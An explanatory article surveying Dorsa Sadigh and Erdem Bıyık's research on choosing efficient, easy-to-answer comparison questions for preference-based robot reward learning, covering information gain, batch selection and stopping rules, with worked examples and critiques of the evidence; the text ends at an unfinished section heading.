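# Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık on efficient and user-friendly preference questions

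## How a robot learns what someone wants from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants. The robot shows the person a small number of behaviours, usually two, and asks which is better. From a series of answers, it estimates a reward function, a rule that scores behaviours by how much the person likes them, and then looks for the behaviour with the highest score. Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık have worked mostly on how to choose the questions, because a person will answer only a limited number.

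More direct ways to find out what someone wants have drawbacks. An engineer can write the reward function by hand, but it is easy to leave something out. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* (2019) describes a car in a computer game that was told to optimise for speed and ended up spinning in a tight circle, because its instructions didn't require it to drive straight. People can score a robot's behaviour instead, but a Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of watching a robot grasp an object and marking the grasp from 0 to 10, which few people could do reliably, let alone precisely. Demonstrations carry more information than scores, but even an expert drone pilot will not fly the fastest possible path, and a robot arm with many joints is awkward for anyone to steer. People also don't always want a robot to behave as they do. Bıyık told Stanford News that "we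 often can't rely on the information people give" in demonstrations, and cited earlier studies in which people wanted autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they do.

Sadigh is an associate professor at Stanford, on partial leave until the end of May 2027 according to Stanford University's *Dorsa Sadigh* page. Bıyık was her first doctoral student, according to the acknowledgments in Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), and is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. USC Lira Lab's *People* page lists robots that learn from human feedback as a special interest of Bıyık's.

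### The learning loop

A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete behaviour of the robot from start to finish: every state it passed through and every action it took. That is far too much detail to learn from directly, so the designer supplies a function Φ that boils a trajectory down to a few numbers, its features. For a car these might be its speed, its alignment with the lane and its distance to the nearest other car. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

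R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ)

The reward weights ω represent how much the person cares about each feature. The designer has fixed Φ, so the robot only has to learn ω.

People do not answer perfectly, so the robot also needs a model of their mistakes. The usual choice is the softmax model, which has its roots in the psychology of choice. If the robot shows trajectories A and B, the probability that the person picks A is

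P(A | ω) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ω·(Φ(A) − Φ(B))))

When the two rewards are equal, the model gives each trajectory a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Errors are therefore common when the rewards are close and rare when one trajectory is much better, which seems about right for most people. Making ω longer by doubling every weight leaves the trajectories in the same order but makes the predicted answers more consistent.

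The robot's belief is a probability distribution over the possible weights. After each answer, the robot uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of every candidate ω by the probability of that answer under ω, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose there are only two candidates, ω = (1, 0) for a person who cares only about speed and ω = (0, 1) for one who cares only about distance from other cars. In suitable units, trajectory A has speed 3 and distance 1, and B has speed 1 and distance 2. The person picks A.

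| Candidate | Belief before | Probability of picking A | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Distance only | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

One answer has moved the robot's odds in favor of "speed only" from even to about three to one. The second candidate is still possible, because someone who cares about distance would pick A by mistake about a quarter of the time. If the person gave the same answer again, the robot's belief in "speed only" would rise to 0.91. That figure assumes that the two mistakes would be independent, but someone who has misread a video once may well misread it again.

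Real weights can take infinitely many values, so the rescaling step has no simple formula. The robot instead keeps a sample of weight vectors, and a standard way to draw one is the Metropolis algorithm. It starts from some ω and proposes a small random step to a new vector ω′. If the product of prior probability and answer probabilities is higher at ω′, the algorithm moves there. If the product is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one, and otherwise stays put. (In the example above, a proposed step from "speed only" to "distance only" would be accepted 31% of the time.) The unknown total cancels out of the ratio, so the algorithm never has to compute it. After many steps, the algorithm has visited each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the robot's belief, and the robot uses the average of the visited vectors as its estimate.

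The drawback of comparisons is that each one conveys little information. A question with two possible answers can yield at most one bit, enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. Finding one candidate among a thousand therefore takes about ten answers, even if the person never errs and every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. In practice the yield is lower. The answer in the table reduced the robot's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.78. Some questions yield nothing. If A had been one unit faster than B and also one unit farther from other cars, both candidates would have given A the same 73% chance of being chosen, and neither answer would have changed the robot's belief. Sadigh told Stanford News that comparisons are nonetheless much more accurate than demonstrations. If so, the way to make comparisons practical is to avoid asking uninformative ones.

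### APReL, the loop as software

*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) presents a Python library that implements this loop. The library can ask a person to pick the best option, to pick the best or answer "about equal", or to rank the whole set. A user model gives the probability of each answer. The library includes a softmax model, and the researcher can choose which of its parameters to learn. A belief module stores the sampled weights and updates them. A query optimiser searches a fixed set of trajectories for the next question, and an assessment module compares the result with what the researcher knows about the person.

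The optimiser offers five rules for choosing a question. Volume removal selects questions whose answer is hardest to predict, and information gain selects those that should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. The disagreement rule finds two likely weight vectors that conflict and shows the best trajectory for each. Regret and Thompson sampling are suited to finding the best trajectory without necessarily learning the weights precisely. The library can also produce several questions at once, by greedy selection, medoids, boundary medoids, successive elimination or determinantal point processes, so the person does not have to wait between answers.

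To use APReL, a researcher needs a feature function and a simulator with the interface of OpenAI Gym, a common standard for such environments. APReL's *Example* page demonstrates the whole process with Mountain Car, a small game in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The features are the car's lowest position, highest position and average speed. The program generates ten random trajectories and asks ten questions, which the developers answered with the aim of getting the car as far up the hill as possible. The learned weights were −0.28, 0.73 and 0.62, which reward the car for going far back, far forward and fast. A separate learning algorithm then trained a driver on this reward, and the car reached the flag. This is a nice demonstration but an easy case, because ten trajectories allow only 45 different pairs and the features already describe more or less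 everything that matters in the game.

The 2021 paper left several features for later versions of APReL, including questions about how much better one option is, rewards that change over time, mixtures of several people's rewards, and rewards modeled as Gaussian processes or neural networks. Development of the original library seems to have slowed since. Code Maven's *Stanford-ILIAD*, which lists the Stanford group's public code with entries up to October 2024, dates the last change to APReL to December 16, 2023. Bıyık's group at the USC Lira Lab has updated its copy to work with Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, and that copy is probably a better starting point for newcomers.

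### Test tasks and measures of success

The same few test tasks recur throughout this work. In Driver, a simulated car shares a road with another car, and the person says which of two manoeuvres they prefer. In Tosser, a simulated robot throws an object towards baskets. Lunar Lander is a Gym game about landing a spacecraft gently. The Fetch tasks use the arm of a mobile robot called Fetch, for instance to reach for an object or put a banana on a shelf.

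Most experiments on these tasks begin with a simulated person. The researchers choose the "true" weights ω*, let a program answer questions according to the softmax model, and check how close the estimate ω̂ comes. The usual measure is the alignment score, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

m = (ω*·ω̂) / (‖ω*‖ ‖ω̂‖)

A score of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

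A high alignment score does not guarantee good behaviour. If the true weights are (0.8, 0.6) and the learned weights are (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Yet given a choice between a trajectory with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1), the person wants the first and the robot picks the second. A robot can also score low and behave correctly. If two features always rise and fall together by the same amount, and the person cares about only one of them, a robot that puts all its weight on the other scores 0 but still ranks every trajectory correctly. Mountain Car, where driving fast and climbing high go together, is close to this case. Because the score is a cosine, it ignores the length of ω, so it doesn't show when a robot has the right priorities but badly misjudges how noisy the answers are. Computing the score also requires the true weights, which nobody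 has for a real person.

The log-likelihood of held-out answers avoids the last two problems. The researcher sets some answers aside, lets the robot learn from the rest, and averages the logarithm of the probability that the learned model gave to each answer the person chose. Random guessing between two options scores −0.69. A model that gives one option a probability of 88% scores −0.13 if the person chooses that option but −2.1 if they choose the other, so overconfidence can lower the average sharply. The measure works for any kind of reward function and for real people. But it depends on which questions are in the test set, and a person who answers erratically will lower the score of even a perfect model.

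### Hand-made features and a linear reward

The most serious objection to this set-up is that it depends on the designer's choice of features. Someone who cares about a smooth ride cannot teach that preference to a robot whose only features are speed and distance, however many questions they answer. The robot may not detect this, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so the robot can become confident in the least bad of them. The weighted sum also limits the preferences the robot can represent. If speed is a feature, the reward can rise or fall with speed, but it cannot peak at 60 kilometres an hour unless the designer adds "difference from 60" as a feature.

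The Stanford AI Lab post calls the linear assumption "actually pretty mild" because the features could themselves come from a neural network. This is true in principle, because a weighted sum of rich enough features can represent almost anything. But somebody still has to obtain features that capture what the person cares about, and the post lists learning them as future work. Bıyık and colleagues defend the assumption on more practical grounds, as a common way to keep the Bayesian calculation tractable.

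In 2020, Bıyık, Nicolas Huynh, Mykel Kochenderfer and Sadigh proposed modeling the reward with a Gaussian process instead of a weighted sum, and a journal version was published in print in April 2024. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, and here it encodes little more than the expectation that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The reward can then peak at 60 without any help from the designer, although the designer still has to pick the features. However, each answer gives the most information about trajectories close to the ones in the question, whereas under a linear reward it gives information about all of them.

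Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a neural network to compute the reward from the robot's raw state at each moment. A belief over all the network's weights is hard to maintain. Their standard network has two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone, and a table of how the uncertainties in these weights relate to each other would have nearly 17 million entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on a small set of answers and records how its weights move. It then finds the 200 directions that account for most of the movement and keeps a bell-shaped belief over only those, which needs a table of 40,000 entries. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter, a classic tool for tracking uncertain quantities, approximates the softmax model by a straight line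 near the current estimate and updates the belief in one step, without reprocessing old answers. To choose the next question by information gain, the program draws 100 complete networks from the belief.

On 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF matched or beat four other methods at predicting held-out answers, measured by log-likelihood. It also ran about five times as fast as the common alternative of training several separate networks. But when Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train robot controllers, all the methods led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of controllers trained with the true reward.

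The main experiments also used computer-generated answers. None of the methods predicted well with answers from a crowd of real people. Zhou and Bıyık attribute this to differences between the people, because a belief with a single peak can represent only one set of preferences. The method also still depends partly on good features. For camera images, it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another network has already learned to extract, because the computation needed for each update grows with the cube of the input's size.

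## Choosing questions that are informative and easy to answer

For each question, the robot must choose from a huge number of possible pairs of trajectories. An intuitive approach is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict, since the robot learns little from an answer it could have guessed. In 2017 Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia turned this idea into a rule called volume removal.

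### Volume removal and how it fails

When the robot updates its belief after an answer, the new probabilities sum to less than 1 until it rescales them, and the missing part is the "volume" that the answer has removed. Let p(q) be the probability of answer q, averaged over the robot's belief. Answer q leaves a volume of p(q), and it comes up with probability p(q), so the expected volume removed is

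1 − Σ p(q)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. For two options the maximum is 0.5, which the rule reaches whenever the robot expects each answer half the time.

A person's answer can be unpredictable because the robot doesn't know what they want or because they can't choose. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that reaches for a plate and knows only that the person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads it to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 m/s is better. This splits the range in half, but nobody could see the difference. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 m/s also splits the range in half, and most people could answer it.

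In the extreme case, all K options in a question are the same trajectory. Every ω then gives each option a probability of 1/K, so the question scores 1 − 1/K, the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues used this reasoning to prove that a question with identical options is a global optimum of volume removal, even though the answer cannot change the robot's belief. They attribute volume removal's success in earlier experiments to an imperfect search for the best question, which tends to stop at a local optimum that may be more informative than the global one.

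### Information gain

Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest information gain, the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about ω. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. A 50/50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95.3/4.7 choice (the softmax prediction for options 3 reward units apart) has 0.275 bits, and a certain outcome has none. What the answer tells the robot about the weights equals, on average, what the weights would tell it about the answer, so the information gain of a question Q is also

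H(q | Q) − E_ω H(q | ω, Q)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew ω, averaged over its belief about ω. That remaining uncertainty could come only from the person's own inconsistency, so the second term measures how hard the question is to answer.

Suppose that the robot has narrowed the weights down to two equally likely vectors, and compare three questions:

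| Question | Chance of picking A under each ω | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical options | 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Options 3 reward units apart, opposite favourites | 95.3%, 4.7% | 1 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.5 |
| Options 3 reward units apart, same favourite | 95.3%, 95.3% | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.09 |

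Volume removal gives the same score to the question with near-identical options and the question with opposite favourites, while information gain scores them very differently. The question with the same favourite is as easy for the person as the one with opposite favourites, but it is worthless because the robot can already predict the likely answer. Ease matters only when the answer also helps distinguish between the candidates, but then it matters a lot. If the options in the opposite-favourites question were 1 reward unit apart instead of 3, making the choice harder, the information gain would fall from 0.725 bits to 0.16.

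In practice, the robot draws M sample vectors from its belief and computes

(1/M) Σ_q Σ_ω P(q | Q, ω) · log₂( P(q | Q, ω) / p(q) )

where p(q) is now the average over the samples. Volume removal needs the same answer probabilities, so the two rules take about the same amount of computing.

The formula has no separate term for ease. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the longer journal version of this work, stress that easy questions are not "a heuristic addition", because a robot has to ask things people can answer accurately to get information. The criterion already existed in Bayesian active learning, the study of how a program should choose its own data. The 2019 paper cites work by David MacKay from 1992 and a 2011 paper by Neil Houlsby and colleagues whose title mentions preference learning. The contribution was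 to apply the criterion to robot trajectories, show what was wrong with the rule then in use, and test both on people.

### Letting people answer "About Equal"

Even a good rule will sometimes produce a close call, and forcing a choice then adds noise. Bıyık and colleagues therefore let the person answer "About Equal". Their model, based on one that K. Krishnan published in 1977, has a threshold δ for the smallest difference in reward that the person notices:

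P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

P(B) is the same as P(A) with the two rewards swapped. When δ is 0, the person never answers "About Equal" and the model reduces to the ordinary softmax. With δ = 1 and equal rewards, the person answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. When A's reward is 3 units higher, they pick A 88% of the time and answer "About Equal" 10% of the time. They wrongly pick B 2% of the time, compared with 5% under the ordinary model.

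The extra answer also means that identical options are no longer a global optimum of volume removal, though they come close. With answer probabilities of 27%, 27% and 46%, they score 0.64, and the highest possible score for three answers is 0.67. Their information gain is still zero.

A designer will rarely know a person's δ, so in another simulation the researchers gave each simulated person a random δ between 0 and 2, and the robot had to learn it along with the weights. It learned more slowly than a robot that was given δ, but faster than one that forced a choice. Allowing "About Equal" answers helps partly by avoiding mistakes and partly because the answers themselves are informative. When the researchers discarded these answers, performance dropped on three of the four test tasks.

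### Tests on simulated and real people

The main simulations used Driver, Tosser, a Fetch reaching task and an abstract linear system with six state variables. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people with randomly drawn weights. The robot picked each question from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. Information gain reached high alignment scores faster than volume removal on all four tasks, with and without the "About Equal" option. It also outperformed volume removal on the three tasks the researchers repeated with a continuous search instead of a fixed list of pairs.

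Information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Two random trajectories usually differ a lot, so choosing between them is fairly easy, whereas volume removal selects pairs that are hard to compare. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dropping volume removal, which made questions unusually hard. The simulated people also answered according to exactly the model the robot used to judge difficulty, which favours information gain.

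The studies with real people are more convincing on that point. Fifteen people took part in Driver and Tosser, and twelve watched a physical Fetch arm. Each participant first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy the choice had been from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the options apart.

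Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart. Information gain largely avoided this, and the difference was significant on Driver and Tosser. At the end, participants compared the best trajectory under each set of learned weights and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left Fetch out of this comparison because computing the best trajectory for the arm would have taken too long.

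These are good results for such small groups, and asking the questions blind and in mixed order rules out the most obvious biases. But the participants never saw random questions, so the studies do not show that people find questions chosen by information gain any easier than random ones. Participants also had to pick one of the two trajectories every time, so the only evidence for "About Equal" comes from simulations.

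### When the model of the person is wrong

A robot using information gain can identify easy questions only if its model of the person is right, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Under the softmax model, a question is easy when the trajectories' rewards are far apart, regardless of how the trajectories look. If someone cares a lot about a small difference in height, the model counts the choice as easy, even if they can't see the difference from where they are standing.

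The researchers propose learning a model for each user, and show how to estimate a person's overall consistency alongside the weights. This would help with users who are more careless or more careful than average, but not with the invisible difference in height, because a single number for consistency makes every question easier or harder together. The researchers also suggest giving the person's uncertainty more weight in the formula, or penalising questions in which several features differ at once, so that the person can see what the choice is about.

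### Learning weights that make no difference

Choosing questions by information gain means trying to remove all uncertainty about ω, even though many different weights can lead to the same behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors for Driver. For each vector, they measured how far it was from a user's true weights and how much worse the best trajectory under it was for that user. The distances were spread evenly, but the losses clustered around a few values, which suggests that large regions of the weight space lead to the same drive.

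Their maximum regret rule compares pairs of weight vectors by finding the best trajectory for each and measuring how badly it does under the other's weights. It asks about the two trajectories with the largest combined loss, after accounting for how likely both vectors are. If one vector rewarded only speed and the other only distance, the question would show the fastest trajectory and the most cautious one. Information gain would probably also rate that question highly. The rules differ when two vectors have different weights but the same best trajectory. Maximum regret ignores that difference, while information gain may use a question to resolve it.

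Such pairs also tend to be easy to choose between, because each option is poor for anyone who wants the other. In simulations on Driver, the average chance of a correct answer was 0.94 for maximum regret and 0.84 for information gain. Information gain recovered the weights more accurately, but the resulting behaviour was about equally good. With more features, maximum regret did better. In a version of Driver with extra features, three quarters of its runs had almost no remaining loss after eight questions, whereas information gain improved little after the sixth. In a navigation task with 19 weights, both rules produced very easy questions (0.99), but maximum regret found good routes sooner. Wilde and colleagues used only simulated users and called for a study with real ones.

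*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, which Bıyık co-wrote with Ellis, Ghosal and others in 2024, calls the information gain criterion "flawed" for the same reason. It also points out that maximum regret requires finding the best trajectory for any given weights, which can take a lot of computation. The same calculation kept Fetch out of the final comparison in 2019.

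Their own rule lets the designer define what it means for two reward functions to agree. For instance, they might agree if they predict the same answers or rank a set of trajectories the same way. The robot then asks the question that it expects will make two reward functions drawn at random from its belief agree the most. Information gain is the special case in which the measure of agreement is the log-probability of the weights themselves. The designer can also measure agreement on the trajectories that the robot will face later instead of the ones in the questions.

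Ellis and colleagues tested this by having the robot learn in one setting and checking the result in another. In one experiment, a simulated Sawyer arm asked where to hold a spoon when feeding someone, and they then tested the learned reward on a different arm, a Jaco. In another, the program learned writing preferences using real comments from a veterinary forum and applied them to a philosophy forum. The new rules beat information gain in both experiments and in a synthetic test with 15 features. So there is a strong case that information gain wastes some questions, particularly when there are many features or the robot will work somewhere new, but it rests entirely on answers simulated by a program.

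### What people make of the questions

Evidence from real people suggests that informative questions can also mislead them about what a robot knows. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) argue that this happens because people treat a robot's questions as a sign of its knowledge. (Dylan Losey also co-wrote the 2019 paper.) In their example, a robot has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. An informative question might show one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and never stacks them. This tests height clearly, but the person may well conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

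Their remedy adds a second term to information gain, one that estimates what a person would infer from the last few questions. They assume people think a robot is unsure about what varies between the options and sure about what stays the same. The robot then favours questions that give an accurate impression of what it has learned. For the dishes, both options would end with a proper stack but differ in height along the way.

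Ten people taught a Fetch arm three tasks under each rule, with eight questions per task. They found the pure information-gain questions harder to answer and less revealing (p < 0.01 for both), but their ratings of what the robot had learned did not differ significantly (p = 0.233). With only ten people, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. In a second study, ten other people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to twelve questions. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions, but participants answered all twelve with information gain and typically stopped after about six with the combined rule.

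Information gain therefore produces easier questions than volume removal, but people found another rule's questions easier still. In simulations, Habibian and colleagues found that information-gain questions become harder as learning proceeds. The table above suggests why. Early on, the robot can find pairs of trajectories that differ greatly in reward and that the candidates disagree about. Once the remaining candidates agree on all the large differences, only pairs with similar rewards are left to ask about.

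*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related reason for frustration. Information gain favours options that are tied under the robot's current estimate, because the answer then breaks the tie. With a linear reward, these options tend to have feature vectors at right angles to the estimated weights. As the estimate approaches the truth, the vectors are also nearly at right angles to the true weights, so the options' reward is close to zero and the person keeps seeing mediocre behaviour even though the robot is learning.

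Their method, CMA-ES-IG, builds on an evolutionary search that samples trajectories from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the ones that the person ranks highly. On its own, this search shows better and better options, but they are often too similar to tell apart. CMA-ES-IG divides the samples into clusters and shows the centre of each, so the options improve and remain distinct. In simulations, information gain was better at recovering the weights with four or eight features and worse with 16 or 32. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the work, reports that with eight features, the options people would see over 30 questions had an average reward of 0.746 with CMA-ES-IG and about zero with information gain.

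Both papers describe the same study, in which 14 people ranked three behaviours at a time. The participants taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot called Blossom to express emotions.

| Average rating | CMA-ES-IG | Evolutionary search alone | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Visible adaptation (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
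| Overall rank (0 = worst, 2 = best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Information gain did not differ significantly from CMA-ES-IG in ease of use. It scored lower on visible adaptation, such as whether the robot had become more competent over time, even though participants could press a button at any time to see the robot's current best guess. It also came last on average when participants ranked the three methods. The overall preference for CMA-ES-IG over information gain was large and statistically significant (p = 0.009), although the participants were a convenience sample of university students, and the group was so small that the researchers pooled the results for the two robots.

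## Saving the user's time with batches and a stopping rule

The person has to wait while the robot computes a good question. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured this delay on five simulated tasks. Each question took 79 to 189 seconds when the robot chose them one at a time, but about 4 to 6 seconds on average when it chose them in batches of ten. At the slower speeds, a session of 15 questions would mean 20 to 47 minutes of waiting. In an extended version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) note that participants in an earlier study raised concerns about the speed.

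When the robot asks questions one at a time, it has to draw a new sample of weights with the Metropolis algorithm after every answer and then search for the best pair of trajectories. Batches let it do both only once for every ten questions. Several people can also answer a batch at the same time, as long as they want roughly the same thing. But the robot chooses the whole batch before it has any answers, so it can't use the first nine to choose the tenth question, and it will usually need more questions to learn the same amount.

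### Choosing ten questions out of 500,000

Under a linear reward, a question comparing options A and B is fully described by the difference between their features, ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B). Each question is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and nearby points represent nearly the same question.

The robot generates 500,000 random pairs of trajectories once, at the start. Before each batch, it draws 1,000 weight vectors from its belief, scores all the pairs and keeps the best 200. The 2018 paper used volume removal for the scores, and the 2024 version switched to information gain because flaws in volume removal had since been found. The robot then has to pick ten of the 200.

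Choosing the ten highest-scoring questions works badly. A small change in ψ barely changes the score, so the closest neighbours of the best question also score highly, and the batch fills up with near-duplicates. Suppose four equally likely candidates for ω differ in two ways, such as whether the person likes speed and whether they like smooth turns. A question that tests one of these differences, with options 3 reward units apart, yields 0.725 bits. Two such questions yield 1.45 bits if each tests a different one, but only 0.89 if they are copies of the same question.

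The ideal method would score each possible batch by how much its answers would reveal together. But there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten questions from 200. A computer that checked a million batches a second would need about 700 years, and each check would involve 1,024 possible combinations of answers. So the researchers looked for shortcuts that keep the questions in a batch different from one another.

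The medoids method sorts the 200 points into ten clusters and takes the most central question in each. It doesn't use the exact centre of a cluster because there may be no pair of trajectories with that ψ. Boundary medoids first keeps only the points on the outer surface of the cloud, then clusters them, which spreads the chosen questions further apart.

Successive elimination finds the two questions that are closest together, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left. Suppose three questions lie at positions 0, 1 and 5 on a line, with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the robot needs two. The first two are closest, so it deletes the one with 0.6 and keeps the other two. Choosing by score alone would have kept the first two. The method ignores how much lower an isolated question scores, but this probably does little harm when all 200 have already passed the first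 selection. The question with the highest score always survives, because it never has the lower score in a pair.

### Determinantal point processes

The 2024 paper adds a method that weighs quality against variety more explicitly. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets of dissimilar items. Its main ingredient is a table L with an entry for every pair of questions:

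L_ij = q_i · S_ij · q_j

Here q_i is the quality of question i, in this case its information gain, and S_ij is the similarity of questions i and j:

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical questions and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its questions. For two questions, the determinant is L₁₁L₂₂ − L₁₂², which works out as

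q₁² · q₂² · (1 − S₁₂²)

Two questions of quality 1 with a similarity of 0.9 score 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the second question has a quality of only 0.7 but the similarity is 0.1, the score is 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.485, so the more varied pair scores higher. Each question can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its quality, with similar questions pointing in similar directions. The score is a determinant, equal to the square of the area that two arrows span, or of the volume for a larger batch, so two long arrows pointing in nearly the same direction score low.

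A designer who cares more about quality can raise each q to a power γ. With γ = 3, the varied pair would score 0.12, less than the near-duplicates. Bıyık and colleagues used γ = 1 and set σ to the typical distance between the two closest of ten random points in a unit cube with one dimension per feature.

Finding the batch with the largest determinant is too hard to do exactly, so the robot uses a greedy method: it starts with the best single question and keeps adding whichever one increases the determinant the most. The researchers also devised a slower algorithm with a better guarantee, but its result is still only certain to be within a factor of eᵏ of the maximum for a batch of k questions, or about 22,000 for ten. The support for the greedy method therefore comes from experiments. *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives* (2026) also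 uses greedy selection, with the same product of quality and similarity, to choose materials for a dataset.

### Results in simulation and with people

In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh compared the first four methods on an abstract linear system, over ten runs. The methods ranked, from worst to best, top ten, medoids, boundary medoids and successive elimination. All three alternatives beat the top ten significantly, and successive elimination also beat medoids significantly, but the other differences were less certain (p < 0.13). Choosing one question at a time led to the most learning per question on this system, but it did poorly on Lunar Lander and Tosser, probably because its search through continuous trajectories got stuck on mediocre questions.

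The 2024 test was larger, with 100 random reward functions on each of five tasks. The simulated users answered 60 questions, or 90 for Lunar Lander, and never made a mistake. The determinantal method learned fastest on every task except Lunar Lander, where successive elimination was fastest. Both generally did better than simulated annealing, a general-purpose search for the batch with the highest joint information gain. The researchers stopped that search after the same amount of computing time as the other two methods. Boundary medoids, medoids and the top ten took the last three places, in that order.

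Testing with error-free users probably makes variety among the questions look somewhat more valuable than it is. Such users gain almost nothing from a near-duplicate question, but it gives a real person a chance to correct a mistake.

The study with real people is much less informative about the methods because it tested only one. Ten people each answered 150 questions for Driver and 150 for Tosser, all chosen by successive elimination with volume removal. The robot learned sensible driving after about 70 questions and reasonable throws after about 100. It also picked up individual differences. One person preferred a collision to leaving the road, and people aimed for different baskets in Tosser. Without a comparison, the study does not show that batches saved anyone time or that they beat random questions. The 2024 paper reports the same study, so its evidence for the determinantal method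 comes entirely from simulations.

Zhou and Bıyık found that actively chosen questions can lose their advantage when real people answer them. On their crowd-sourced data, no method learned better from questions it had chosen than from random ones, although this may not hold for a single user.

### How much of the speed-up comes from batching

The Stanford AI Lab post reports a speed-up of 15 to 50 times in the 2018 tests. However, the comparison favours batches, because the batch methods picked from a ready-made list of candidates, while the one-at-a-time method searched through continuous trajectories for every question. Both papers acknowledge this but argue that even with a ready-made list, a robot asking one question at a time would have to score the candidates and run the Metropolis algorithm after every answer instead of after every tenth.

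This is a good reason to expect batches to be faster, but not 50 times faster. Picking one question from the list should take no longer than picking ten, so batches of ten can speed things up by a factor of ten at most. The rest of the improvement must come from using a list instead of continuous search. The 2024 timings are consistent with this. Batches took about 3 to 4 seconds per question, or roughly half a minute per batch, while continuous search took between 36 and 146 seconds per question. On Driver, the robot could prepare a whole batch in about the time it had needed for a single question.

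The average also doesn't reflect the person's experience of getting ten questions without a pause and then waiting half a minute for the next ten. Bıyık and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and making them larger later, because the robot learns the most from the first few answers and should use them quickly.

### Knowing when to stop

Faster questions still waste the person's time if the robot asks too many. People are not always good at judging this themselves: in the study by Habibian and colleagues, participants who taught with information-gain questions kept going long after the robot was ready. The 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues therefore gives each question a cost c(Q) and has the robot choose the question with the highest

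information gain − c(Q)

If even the best question has a negative score, the robot stops. The cost could represent the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the options are to interpret.

Suppose question X would yield 0.5 bits but carries a penalty of 0.35, because the options differ in many ways at once. Question Y would yield 0.4 bits and carries a penalty of 0.1. The robot asks Y, which is worth 0.3 after the penalty, compared with 0.15 for X. Later, when the robot knows more, X would yield only 0.2 bits and the best question like Y only 0.08. Both yields are now smaller than their penalties, so the robot stops.

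The main experiment gave a lower cost to questions that were easier to interpret, meaning those where one feature differed much more than all the others. The designer still has to choose the overall level of the cost. For each of 100 simulated users, the researchers found the point where the alignment score had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row, and worked out which cost would have made the robot stop there. They then used the average of these costs on 100 new simulated users. On all four tasks, the robot stopped when total information minus total cost was close to its maximum. A version with the same cost for every question did similarly well.

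This shows that the rule can find a good stopping point once somebody has set the cost correctly, which is the hard part. The calibration relies on the alignment score, so it only works on simulated users. If real people find questions more tiring than the designer assumed, the robot will ask too many. The researchers did not test the rule on real people.

### Deciding when to interrupt

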